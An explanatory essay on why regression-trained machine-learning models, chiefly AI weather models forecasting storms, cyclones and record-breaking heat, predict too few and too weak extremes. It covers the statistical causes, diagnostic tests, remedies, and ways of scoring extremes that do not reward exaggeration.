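# Restoring the extreme outcomes that machine-learning models smooth away

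## Why a model that minimises average error predicts too few extremes

Most machine-learning models that predict a number, such as tomorrow's peak wind speed, learn by minimising their average error on past cases. Even when their average accuracy is excellent, they tend to predict extremes too rarely and make the ones they do predict too weak. This is largely because, when the input leaves several outcomes possible, the single number with the lowest expected error usually lies between the highest and lowest of them. Meteorologists have measured the effect most thoroughly because they can check their forecasts against the weather every day, so most of the evidence concerns wind, heat and rain. The same arithmetic applies to other models that average over rare outcomes, including the reward models and automated judges that score the outputs of language models.

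Forecasts of Storm Ciarán are a clear example of machine-learning models underestimating an extreme. The storm struck northern France and southern England on 2 November 2023, killed at least sixteen people across northern Europe and left about 1.2 million French households without electricity. Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, compared forecasts of the storm from four machine-learning models with forecasts from conventional models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere. Two days ahead, all four machine-learning models had the track nearly right and predicted a central pressure between 951 and 955 hectopascals, close to the actual 954. But they predicted peak winds of only 25 or 26 metres per second. The physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF)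 gave 36, and the centre's best after-the-fact estimate was 34.

That is lower even than the peak of 30 in ERA5, the coarser reconstruction of past weather on which the four models were trained. Forecasts made with the ERA5 system were not too weak, so Charlton-Perez and colleagues think the training data are unlikely to be the cause. The gap matters because economic loss is commonly assumed to grow with the cube of the gust speed above some threshold, and a 15 percent shortfall in wind speed is already a shortfall of nearly 40 percent in its cube.

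The successors to these 2022 and 2023 models have the same weakness. *Severe storms in the age of machine learning* (Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson, 2026) examined how ECMWF's machine-learning system, AIFS, handled two storms of 2025, Éowyn and Amy. AIFS captured the tracks and general shape of both but underestimated their peak winds, though sparse wind stations make the exact shortfall hard to determine. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) tested the single-forecast version of AIFS on 70 tropical cyclones of 2025. The mean absolute error in peak wind was 28.9 knots and the mean bias was −28.8 knots, so practically every sizeable error was an underestimate. When Typhoon Sinlaku intensified in April 2026, the German weather service's operational model AICON produced a weaker storm than the service's physics-based model, whose storm was also too weak (*AICON*, 2026).

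Besides averaging, Allen and colleagues blame the grid for the shortage of extremes, because its cells are too coarse to hold the core of a cyclone. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, a model that produces many possible forecasts instead of one average forecast. FGN placed the cyclones of 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90 percent of 41 storms, but it still tended to make their peak winds too weak. Averaging is the part of the problem that can be derived mathematically, without examining any model.

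### The prediction with the lowest expected error

A point prediction is a single value with no statement of uncertainty, such as "26 metres per second". Suppose that a storm will hit one of two towns, each with probability one half, and will bring a wind of 40 metres per second to the town it hits and 10 to the other. A forecaster who commits to one town is exactly right half the time. The other half, the forecast is wrong by 30 in both towns, so the summed squared error is 1,800, or 900 on average over the two cases. A forecaster who predicts 25 for both towns is always wrong by 15 in each, so the summed squared error is always 450. The second forecast has half the average squared error of the first, even though it describes weather that cannot happen.

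A storm predicted at full strength in the wrong place counts as two errors, one where it was forecast but didn't arrive and one where it arrived but wasn't forecast. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, point out that it was only a nuisance when people used squared error to compare finished physics-based models. But training a model to minimise squared error pushes it towards smooth forecasts.

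The general result takes one line. For any point prediction x, and taking all averages over the outcomes Y that remain possible given the input,

E[(Y − x)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − x)².

The variance term does not depend on x. The other term is zero only when x equals E[Y], so the best prediction under squared error is the conditional mean, the average of the outcomes possible for a given input.

Minimising expected absolute error gives the median instead of the mean. Raising the forecast x by a small step adds that step to the error when the outcome lies below x and subtracts it when the outcome lies above. The expected error therefore stops falling once half the probability lies on each side. For rare events, the median can be worse than the mean. With ten equally likely towns instead of two, the conditional mean is a wind of 13 everywhere, while the median is 10, which means no storm anywhere,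 yet no forecast has a lower expected absolute error. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) sets out which error measures go with which summary of the distribution. It also warns that absolute percentage error, which is popular in business forecasting, tends to favour forecasts far below both the mean and the median.

Averaging removes the most detail at small scales, which are the least predictable, so it weakens a storm's winds more than it distorts the track. Wind patterns thousands of kilometres across steer the storm, and forecasters can predict them days ahead, so the possible tracks stay fairly close together and their average is still a sensible track. The storm's core is small, so a modest shift in its position greatly changes the wind at any one point, and averaging over the possible positions weakens the strongest winds. Subich and colleagues show this with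 Hurricane Ian in 2022. Five days ahead, GraphCast, one of the four models from the Ciarán comparison, predicted the hurricane's position to within about 125 kilometres but made it unrealistically weak.

### A worked example

Subich and colleagues also give a one-variable version of the argument, and it is worth working through with numbers. Let the outcome Y follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One can think of it as peak wind, measured in standard deviations from its usual value. Let the prediction X also be normal with mean 0, with standard deviation s and a correlation of r with Y. The correlation stands for how much the model knows, and the modeller is free to choose s by stretching or shrinking the predictions. The expected squared error is

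E[(X − Y)²] = s² + 1 − 2sr.

The expected squared error is smallest at s = r. If r = 0.8, the best predictions have a standard deviation of 0.8 and an expected squared error of 0.36. Predictions with the full natural variability, s = 1, have an expected squared error of 0.40. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore make predictions with a fifth less spread than the real outcomes, because this lowers its error by a tenth.

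Narrowing the spread by a fifth is harmless near the middle of the distribution but not in the tail, the rare and extreme end. Outcomes above 3 have probability 0.00135, while predictions above 3 have probability of about 0.00009, some 15 times less. When Y equals 3, the prediction averages 1.92. The model predicts a value above 3 only about 4 percent of the time when the outcome exceeds 3.

None of this depends much on the bell curve. For any distribution, the variance of the outcome is the variance of the conditional mean plus the average variance that remains once the input is known, which here is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Conditional means therefore vary less than outcomes unless the input determines the outcome completely. For any threshold, the total amount by which conditional means exceed it is also never greater than the total for outcomes. The number of exceedances, however, can be greater.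 In the ten-towns example, every forecast exceeds a threshold of 12, but only a tenth of the outcomes do. Forecasts reliably produce too few exceedances in the far tail, but less reliably at moderate thresholds.

How fast it grows depends on the kind of tail, which is the subject of extreme value theory. Balkema, de Haan and Pickands showed in the 1970s that, for a very wide class of distributions, the distribution of excesses (the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold) approaches one family, the generalised Pareto distribution, as the threshold rises. In this family, the probability that an excess is larger than y is (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with tail index 1/ξ, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With an index of 3, doubling an already extreme value divides the probability of exceeding it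 by about eight. As ξ goes to zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/β), and the tail is of the Gumbel type, to which the normal distribution belongs. If ξ is negative, outcomes have an upper limit.

In the worked example, which has a Gumbel-type tail, the shortfall grows with the threshold. Predictions exceed 2 about 4 times less often than outcomes do, 3 about 15 times less often, and 4 about 110 times less often. Shrinking an outcome with a tail index of 3 by the same fifth would only halve the frequency of extremes at every high threshold. This comparison is only a guide, because the conditional mean of a heavy-tailed outcome need not be a uniformly shrunken version of that outcome. If the tail index is below 2, the variance is infinite and expected squared error is no longer a usable target.

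### The same prediction is calibrated

The prediction is calibrated in the sense that goes with squared error, even though it has looked biased so far. Whatever the model predicts, the average outcome matches the prediction. For example, Y averages exactly 2 when the model predicts 2, and 3 when it predicts 3.

Both statements are true of the same model because one is about cases grouped by prediction and the other about cases grouped by outcome. With s = 0.8, the outcome is the prediction plus a surprise, Y = X + e, where e is independent of X and has a standard deviation of 0.6. The surprises average out to zero among cases with the same prediction, but an outcome of 3 usually requires both a high prediction (1.92 on average) and a large upward surprise (1.08 on average). That 1.08 could not have been predicted from the inputs. The model has made no error by the standard of its training,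 so further tuning on the same loss and inputs will not recover the missing extremes.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The AI models predicted records too rarely, so most of their errors were misses. The physics-based model predicted records more often, and its errors were mostly false alarms. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration, and little from how much information the forecasts carried. These results roughly match the example. A physics-based forecast is one possible course of the weather, with roughly natural variability, so it resembles the choice s = 1. Multiplying the example's predictions by 1.25 to reach s = 1 changes their calibration but not their information. However, a trained model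 can also fall short of the conditional mean it is meant to predict, which the example rules out by construction.

### Three aims behind "restoring extremes"

Restoring extremes can mean any of three things, and a correction that achieves one can make another worse. The simplest aim is to match their overall frequency, so that over many occasions predictions exceed 3 as often as outcomes do. Another is to get individual extremes right, so that the model predicts about 3 when the outcome will be 3. The third is to give the correct probability of an extreme outcome, which requires more than a point prediction.

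The example allows an exact comparison of the two aims that concern point predictions. All three rows below have r = 0.8 and differ only in how far the modeller stretches the predictions.

| Standard deviation of predictions | Expected squared error | Probability of a prediction above 3 | Average prediction when the outcome is 3 | Average outcome when the prediction is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.00009 | 1.92 | 3.00 |
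| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00135 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.0082 | 3.00 | 1.92 |

At s = 1, the model predicts extremes exactly as often as they occur. That may be nearly all an insurer needs when simulating a thousand years of storms to estimate how often losses pass some level. But most of the predicted extremes fall on the wrong days. When the stretched prediction exceeds 3, the outcome also exceeds 3 only about 28 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for the rarer predictions above 3 at s = 0.8.

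At s = 1.25, the prediction is right on average when an extreme occurs, but it achieves this by predicting extremes six times too often. Stretching adds no information, so it can't usefully give the right value on the right occasion, whereas a higher r can. At r = 0.95, the ordinary squared-error optimum already averages 2.71 when the outcome is 3, and it exceeds 3 too rarely by a factor of only 1.7.

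The remaining aim calls for a predictive distribution, a forecast that gives a probability to every possible outcome. In the example, the correct forecast on a day when X equals 2 is a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.6. It puts the chance of an outcome above 3 at about 4.8 percent, which a forecast of 2 alone would not show. Averaged over all days, these chances equal the true frequency, 0.00135, so the predictions don't need to be stretched.

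To train or judge such forecasts one needs a scoring rule, a function that turns a predictive distribution F and an outcome y into a number, with lower numbers better. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, give the standard definitions. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true distribution can expect no better score than by stating it, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The one most common in weather forecasting is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

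CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is no greater than z, and the second term is 1 if the outcome was no greater than z and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the squared gap between the two over all values of z. For a point prediction it reduces to the absolute error, so point predictions and full distributions can be compared on the same scale. In the example, the average CRPS is 0.48 for the point prediction X and 0.34 for the full distribution around it.

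Calibration has a stricter meaning for distributions. Forecasts are probabilistically calibrated when the probabilities they gave to values no larger than each outcome are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because this check covers the whole range at once, a forecast can pass it while its tail is wrong. Wessel and colleagues therefore define tail calibration at a threshold t by two conditions. First, the average forecast probability of exceeding t must equal the frequency with which outcomes exceed it. Second, to test severity as well as occurrence, the forecast distribution of values beyond t must pass the same evenness check among the outcomes that exceed t.

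Minimising a strictly proper score recovers the true distribution, including its tail, if the model is flexible enough to represent that distribution and has enough data. If either condition fails, the model only approximates the true distribution, and the approximation depends on which proper score is used. A model with a good CRPS may then still have a poorly calibrated tail.

Even a perfect predictive distribution gives less warning of an extreme outcome than people tend to hope. In the example, when the outcome turns out to be 3, the forecast had typically put the chance of exceeding 3 at about 4 percent. That is about 27 times the usual chance and may well justify evacuating a coast, but most such warnings will not be followed by an outcome above 3.

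## Finding the cause of the missing extremes in a given model

In the worked example, extremes go missing only because the input leaves several outcomes possible and the prediction averages over them. Real models can also lose extremes because their inputs are noisy, their training data contain nothing as strong as the event to be forecast, or the values they learned to reproduce are already too weak. These faults look much the same on a plot of predicted against observed peaks, since in each case the highest points fall below the diagonal, but they need different corrections. A loss function that sharpens forecasts can't make up for a lack of strong storms in the training data, and more data won't help if all of it understates wind speeds.

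### Detail that training averages out

The amount of smoothing that minimizes squared error depends on how well the model predicts features of each size. Subich and colleagues derive this by splitting a weather map into waves of different lengths. These waves are spherical harmonics, the counterpart on a sphere of sines and cosines on a line. Each has a wavenumber k, which is larger for shorter waves, and k = 100 corresponds to a wavelength of about 400 kilometres. The squared error of the whole map is the sum of the squared errors of its waves, so each scale can be treated separately.

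Let a be the amplitude of the forecast's waves at some scale (the square root of their total power) and b the amplitude of the real ones. Let c be the coherence, the correlation between forecast and reality at that scale. It is 1 when the two patterns match up to a constant factor and 0 when they are unrelated. The squared error is then

MSE = Σₖ (aₖ² + bₖ² − 2aₖbₖcₖ).

Each term has the same form as s² + 1 − 2sr in the worked example. Its derivative with respect to aₖ is 2aₖ − 2bₖcₖ, so the error is smallest when

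aₖ / bₖ = cₖ.

The best amplitude ratio at each scale is therefore the coherence at that scale. If the coherence is 0.5, waves at half their natural amplitude give an error of 0.75b², while waves at full amplitude give b². If the coherence is zero, waves at full amplitude give an error of 2b² and a blank map gives b², which is the double penalty at a single scale.

Subich and colleagues checked how closely a real model follows the rule by tracking a coarse, one-degree version of GraphCast through training. They looked at temperature at 850 hectopascals, roughly 1.5 kilometres up, in waves of about 400 kilometres. After the model quickly adjusted from random output, the amplitude ratio and the coherence moved closely together. The six-hour forecasts first became smoother, then regained some sharpness as the coherence rose. The network learned to damp these waves faster than it learned to predict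 them, so a model whose training stopped early may be smoother than it needs to be.

GraphCast reaches longer lead times by feeding each six-hour forecast back in as the next input. Late in training, Subich and colleagues lengthened this chain one step at a time, until the loss covered 12 steps, or 72 hours. As the chain lengthened, forecasts at longer lead times became smoother. This is expected, because coherence falls with lead time and a multi-step loss penalises misplaced detail on day three as well as in the first six hours. Anyone with access to a model's checkpoints can see how much smoothing this stage added by comparing checkpoints from before and after it.

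The diagnostic plot shows the amplitude ratio and the coherence against wavenumber at several lead times. If both curves fall together at finer scales, averaging under squared error is enough to explain the lost amplitude. If the amplitude ratio is well below the coherence, the model is smoother than squared error requires, and the causes to check are unfinished training, a restrictive architecture or weak targets. A ratio near one with low coherence means that the forecast has realistic detail in the wrong places, which is typical of physics-based models.

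The plot doesn't show why the coherence is low. Chaos in the atmosphere, noise in the inputs and a mediocre network all reduce coherence, and in each case training on squared error reduces the amplitude too. The plot also averages over the whole map, whereas cyclones fill only about 0.5 percent of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to a figure that Chalumeau and colleagues cite. A good overall match can therefore hide a poor one inside storms, so the comparison is worth repeating on regions cut out around storms.

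If averaging is the cause, the modeller can get individual extremes right more often only by raising the coherence, with better inputs or a better model. Restoring their strength without raising the coherence requires a different training objective, either predicting a distribution or using a loss such as Subich and colleagues' AMSE, which scores amplitude separately from coherence. Smoothing can affect scales much larger than the grid cells. The quarter-degree version of GraphCast has cells about 28 kilometres wide, but its effective resolution, the finest scale it represents at realistic strength, was 1,250 kilometres.

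### Noisy inputs

Astronomers see the same compression when they infer the properties of stars from their spectra. High values come out too low and low values too high. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, traces this to measurement error in the inputs, an effect statisticians call attenuation bias or regression dilution.

Suppose that the outcome is y = βx, but the model receives z, which is x plus random noise. Let S be the standard deviation of x and N that of the noise. A least-squares fit sets the slope to the covariance of z and y divided by the variance of z. Noise that is independent of x adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at βS², but it raises the variance from S² to S² + N². The expected slope is therefore λβ, with

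λ = 1 / (1 + (N/S)²).

When noise and signal are equal, λ is 0.5 and the model predicts only half the true departure from the mean. Ting gives figures for a single spectral feature whose brightness varies by about 10 percent from star to star. λ is 0.99 with measurement noise of 1 percent, 0.9 with about 3 percent, and 0.5 with 10 percent, which he considers typical of distant stars in some large surveys. λ does not depend on the size of the training set or on random errors in the outcomes y, which scatter the fitted slope without shifting its average.

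Neural networks behave similarly. Ting (2026), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on a straight-line relationship, and its predictions followed the same curve as λ. Penalising large weights made no difference. Ting adds that people sometimes mistake attenuation for a shortage of extreme training examples or for noisy labels.

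He is right that it is neither of those, but it is still related to averaging, at least while the inputs in use are as noisy as those in training. The slope λβ is too shallow as an estimate of β, which matters to a physicist who wants the law connecting x and y. But someone who wants to predict y has only the noisy reading z. If signal and noise are both normal with mean zero, the average outcome among cases with reading z is exactly λβz, so the shrunken prediction is the conditional mean. For example, if S, N and β all equal 1, predicting z/2 gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while predicting z, which uses the true slope β, gives 1. The average outcome for readings of 2 is 1, because such readings are high partly due to noise.

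The two descriptions agree exactly in the worked example, where the average prediction was 0.64 times the outcome. This is Ting's factor when the noise is three-quarters as large as the signal. The example could therefore describe either partly unpredictable weather or a fully determined outcome seen through a poor instrument. We cannot tell which from the predictions and outcomes alone. Ting's second paper comes close to this view in remarking that input errors "change the question being asked".

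Noise causes a separate fault when its level differs between training and use. Suppose a model learns from inputs with as much noise as signal and then receives nearly perfect ones. It still halves every departure from the mean, even though the inputs now almost determine the outcomes, so outcomes are on average about twice as far from the mean as predicted. A model trained on clean inputs and used on noisy ones predicts too many extremes. A change in the signal's spread also matters. If the signal's standard deviation doubles while the noise stays the same, the correct multiplier for departures from the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and a model trained on the narrower population shrinks its predictions too much.

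The formula for λ also describes a straight-line fit, which is not always best. For normal noise of any size, the best estimate of the true input is z plus N² times the slope of the log density of readings at z. This equals λz if the signal is normal, but if the signal has a power-law tail, the correction fades as z grows, because an ordinary signal plus normal noise hardly ever produces a very extreme reading. A straight-line fit may then shrink the extremes far more than squared error requires, and a flexible model with enough extreme examples could recover them. Ting's conclusion that model complexity gives no protection depends on inputs being spread evenly over a fixed range, so I would not extend it to heavy tails.

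To test for a mismatch, one can take inputs as noisy as those in use, group the cases by prediction, and plot each group's average outcome against its prediction. If the average outcomes are more extreme than the predictions, the shrinkage is excessive, and retraining with as much noise as the inputs have in use should remove the excess. If the points lie on the diagonal, the shrinkage suits the inputs, and the remedy is better measurement. For example, averaging four independent readings halves the noise, which would raise λ from 0.5 to 0.8. Ting's LatentNN, which estimates the true inputs along with the network's weights, is for cases where the goal is to recover the underlying relationship.

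### Extremes absent from the training data

A model may also miss extremes because its training data contains no strong events. Climate scientists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but stronger or rarer than anything on record. Waiting for one would make testing slow, so Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial ones by withholding storms from the training data in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*.

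Sun and colleagues trained the weather model FourCastNet on five versions of a training set drawn from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. The first was complete. From the second they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly those with a cyclone of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, so as a control they removed a random quarter from the third set but kept all the strong cyclones. The fourth set lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and the fifth only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks from different random starts on each set and tested the resulting 25 models on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023, running each model from 51 slightly different initial states.

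The models trained on the complete set and on the control set forecast the storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. When forecasts began a day before a storm deepened past 988 hectopascals, the models trained without strong cyclones showed some skill on the first day, but then the deepening slowed dramatically and the typical forecast barely got below 980. When forecasts began a day after that point, the storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, and these models weakened it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the models trained on the complete and control sets fell below 970 hectopascals. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 for five days, which means they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. A few of their forecasts for other storms did reach 970, but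 only because the simulation was becoming numerically unstable.

The size of the training set can't explain the failure, because the control models had equally little data and still performed well. Averaging can't explain it either, since models with the same architecture and loss forecast the same storms from the same starting points. The failing models' training data still included plenty of deep lows outside the tropics, but learning from these did not help the models forecast tropical cyclones. Lows outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing moisture. Learning from tropical cyclones in other basins did help. Models trained without strong cyclones in one basin forecast intensification there for all the storms tested, often to well below 970 hectopascals. In the western Pacific, they matched the complete model on 3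 of 13 storms.

A check of whether training covered an extreme should therefore count events with similar dynamics anywhere in the data, not just values of one variable at one place. Plotting forecast intensity over time, with the strongest comparable training event marked, also helps to separate averaging from missing examples. Averaging typically produces a shortfall that starts small and grows with lead time. When examples are missing, forecasts stall near the intensity of the marked event, or drift back towards it if they start beyond it. If there is enough computing power to retrain the model, a more direct test is to remove the strongest remaining events from the training data and see how well the retrained model forecasts them. Sun and colleagues needed about a week on four high-end graphics processors to train one model.

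Ordinary accuracy scores don't help find the cause. The models trained with and without strong cyclones had similar errors for global weather, tropical weather, cyclone tracks, and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. Failures on record-breaking weather, such as those in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, don't identify the cause either, since both averaging and missing training examples could produce them.

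The experiment covers one model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the limit because they learn in much the same way, but they leave open whether some other extremes can be learned from weaker examples. The experiment also doesn't explain why even the complete models made cyclones too weak. Sun and colleagues suggest blurring and the rarity of strong storms as possible causes, and noise may be another. They added random noise with a variance of 0.3 to the inputs during training to keep long forecasts stable, but used only small perturbations in testing, which is the mismatch described above. If the variance refers to standardised inputs, as is usual, λ for a single isolated input would be 0.77. The real effect is probably much smaller, because neighbouring grid points carry overlapping information and a network can average out some of the noise.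 All 25 models were trained with the same noise, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

Giving rare events more weight in the loss cannot help if the training data contains none. Sun and colleagues instead suggest adding strong storms from physics-based simulations. Generative AI models might supply such storms with less computation, but they warn that these models have not yet been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data.

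### Training targets that are too weak

A model can learn a bias from its training targets, because errors that all go in the same direction don't average out as random errors do. Most machine-learning weather models train on analyses, which are maps that combine observations with a physics-based forecast, usually on a grid too coarse to resolve a cyclone's core. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, report that coarse analyses systematically understate cyclone intensity and that models trained on them inherit the bias. Such a model could reproduce its targets perfectly and still underestimate the intensity of every strong cyclone.

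To restore the missing extremes, WeatherNext Cyclones adds better training targets to the existing ones. It is trained on ECMWF analyses and also on IBTrACS, an expert-curated record of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The record takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with some 20 terabytes for the analyses. The model still receives only the coarse analysis as input, but it predicts each cyclone's maximum wind as an extra output. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its average forecast had a smaller intensity error than HAFS, the US weather agency's specialised high-resolution hurricane model. Three days ahead, the error was 3.75 knots smaller.

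WeatherNext Cyclones cut the CRPS for intensity by more than half at many lead times compared with GenCast, an earlier AI model whose winds Alet and colleagues had corrected for a known bias. This is good evidence that the coarse inputs contained more information about intensity than earlier models had extracted, and that resolution was not the only obstacle. It is weaker evidence of how much of the improvement came from the targets, because the two models also differ in architecture and loss. And since the better intensities come from a separate output, the result does not show that the winds on the model's ordinary maps are any stronger.

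Training targets can be tested without a model, by comparing them with independent observations of the same events. The total shortfall is then the gap between observations and targets plus the gap between targets and predictions. For Storm Ciarán, the targets account for 4 metres per second of the missing peak wind and the models for another 4 or 5. This split does not prove what caused the shortfall, because forecasts made with the ERA5 system produced strong enough winds.

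Both parts also appear in the tropical cyclones that Chalumeau and colleagues examined. ERA5 understates cyclone winds, and GenCast trained on ERA5 predicted peak winds below even ERA5's at short and intermediate lead times. They also tested a version of GenCast, and the newer model FGN, after fine-tuning on HRES-fc0, an operational ECMWF analysis with stronger cyclone winds. Both models' winds were still too weak compared with HRES-fc0, and their intensity distributions remained close to ERA5's. The effect of early training on weak targets could therefore persist after fine-tuning, but Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the storms and model versions differed between their two settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Averaging is a less likely explanation for GenCast and FGN than for GraphCast because they generate many possible forecasts, but a scarcity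 of strong storms could still be the cause, as could the light tails of generators driven by Gaussian noise. Training one model on each set of targets and comparing the results on the same storms would give clearer evidence.

Scoring a model against its own training targets cannot reveal this fault. The remedy is to replace the targets or supplement them with direct observations of extremes. If neither is possible, one can correct the finished output against observations.

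### Why smoothing alone does not show which loss caused it

Knowing a model's loss function may not be enough to explain why its forecast is smooth, as Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments*. They tested Pangu-Weather, FuXi and two versions of FengWu on the conditions surrounding ten strong tornadoes in Oklahoma. Among other quantities, they examined the air pressure at which rising surface air would form cloud. Higher values mean a lower cloud base, which favours tornadoes.

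In one-day forecasts, Pangu-Weather's values varied 9.7 percent less across the region than ERA5's, while FuXi's varied only 1.0 percent less. Both models used absolute error as their training loss, so the loss alone can't explain the difference. Luo and colleagues suggest that it may come from FuXi's chain of separate networks and its six-hour steps, whereas Pangu-Weather took a single 24-hour step.

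Their figures also allow a rough check of the rule that the best amplitude ratio equals the correlation, this time with all scales pooled.

| Model | Main training error | Correlation with ERA5 | Spread relative to ERA5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Absolute | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| FengWu V1 | Squared | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| FengWu V2 | Squared | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| FuXi | Absolute | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Pangu-Weather and both versions of FengWu have slightly less spread than the squared-error optimum. FengWu is smoother than Pangu-Weather by about as much as its lower correlation would predict, so its squared-error loss isn't needed to explain the difference. For a roughly symmetrical distribution, the optimum under absolute error is also close to the mean. FuXi has far more spread than its correlation would justify under squared error. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only ten events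 in one region and none of the models was trained to predict the measured quantity directly.

Luo and colleagues say in their discussion of smoothing that their comparisons do not isolate the effect of each model's loss, but in their conclusion they attribute the growth of smoothing with lead time to loss design. Their evidence supports only the first statement. They treat it as a sign of Pangu-Weather's flawed loss that its forecasts were about 25 hectopascals too low where ERA5's values were in the top tenth, and about 9 too high where they were in the bottom 60 percent. But any calibrated, imperfect prediction shows the same pattern when cases are grouped by outcome, whatever the loss.

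An overall bias can also confuse the diagnosis. FengWu's values were about 16 hectopascals too high on average, which pushed more of the map over the threshold for a "high" value and partly hid its smoothing. When Luo and colleagues added the same 16 hectopascals to Pangu-Weather's forecasts, its critical success index (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms) rose from 0.351 to 0.472, even though the forecasts were just as smooth as before. One should remove the average bias before comparing spreads, and attribute smoothing to a loss only after retraining the same model on the same data with a different loss.

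Several causes can operate at once. It makes sense to check the targets first, because the check takes little effort and every later test that uses the targets as the truth depends on its result.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable detail averaged out | Plot amplitude ratio and coherence by scale and lead time | Both fall together at finer scales and longer lead times | Better information, a loss that preserves amplitude, or a predictive distribution |
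| Noisier inputs in training than in use | Group cases by prediction, with inputs as noisy as those in use | Average outcomes are more extreme than the predictions, and retraining with matched noise removes the gap | Match the noise in training to that in use |
| Equally noisy inputs in training and use | Repeat the forecasts with cleaner inputs, retraining to match | Correlation and spread both rise | Better or repeated measurements |
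| Extremes absent from training | Start forecasts beyond the strongest comparable training event, or withhold strong events and retrain | Forecasts stall near the training limit or drift back towards it | New examples from physics-based simulations or from similar events elsewhere |
| Training targets too weak | Compare the targets with independent observations | The targets themselves fall short | Better targets, added observations of extremes, or correction of the output |

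## Measuring performance on extremes without rewarding exaggeration

A test of whether a correction for missing extremes worked should not reward exaggeration. If the test averages a model's errors over only the extreme events that happened, a forecaster can improve the score by exaggerating every forecast. Two comparisons of weather models from 2026, with one author in common, produced very different rankings, largely because they dealt with this problem differently.

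### Record-breaking weather in 2020

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on weather more extreme than anything in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, the period on which most of the AI models had trained. A value in the test year counted as a record if it was above the highest temperature, below the lowest temperature or above the strongest wind for the same grid cell and calendar month in those years. In 2020, the land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of independent events is much smaller, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

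Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. They also tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from ECMWF's operational analyses. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all the AI models predicted wind more accurately. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest root mean squared error at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was greatest in the first few days. They found the same result for 2018, for a range of seasons and climate zones, and when they scored HRES and the operational AI models against the same analysis.

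The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event beat the old record. Most of this error was bias. The models' forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too calm for wind records, and the bias grew with the margin. HRES's errors on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and it underestimated heat and wind records only slightly. The AI models also forecast fewer records than occurred, whereas HRES forecast about as many as its own analysis contained. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

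They also checked how well each model distinguishes record-breaking weather from other weather. Precision is the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall is the share of actual records that the model forecast. Raising all of a model's forecasts by the same number of standard deviations increases its recall but usually lowers its precision, so varying the shift traces a precision-recall curve for each model. HRES had the better curve for every record type and lead time. I find this more convincing than the comparison of errors on records, because it counts false alarms and the shift can compensate for a model that underpredicts extremes.

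### The forecaster's dilemma

The comparison of errors on records is weaker evidence because it selects cases by their outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. Real forecasters face this pressure. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the lack of a warning, though Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives an everyday example, a shop that checks its sales forecast only when the strawberries have run out by midday.

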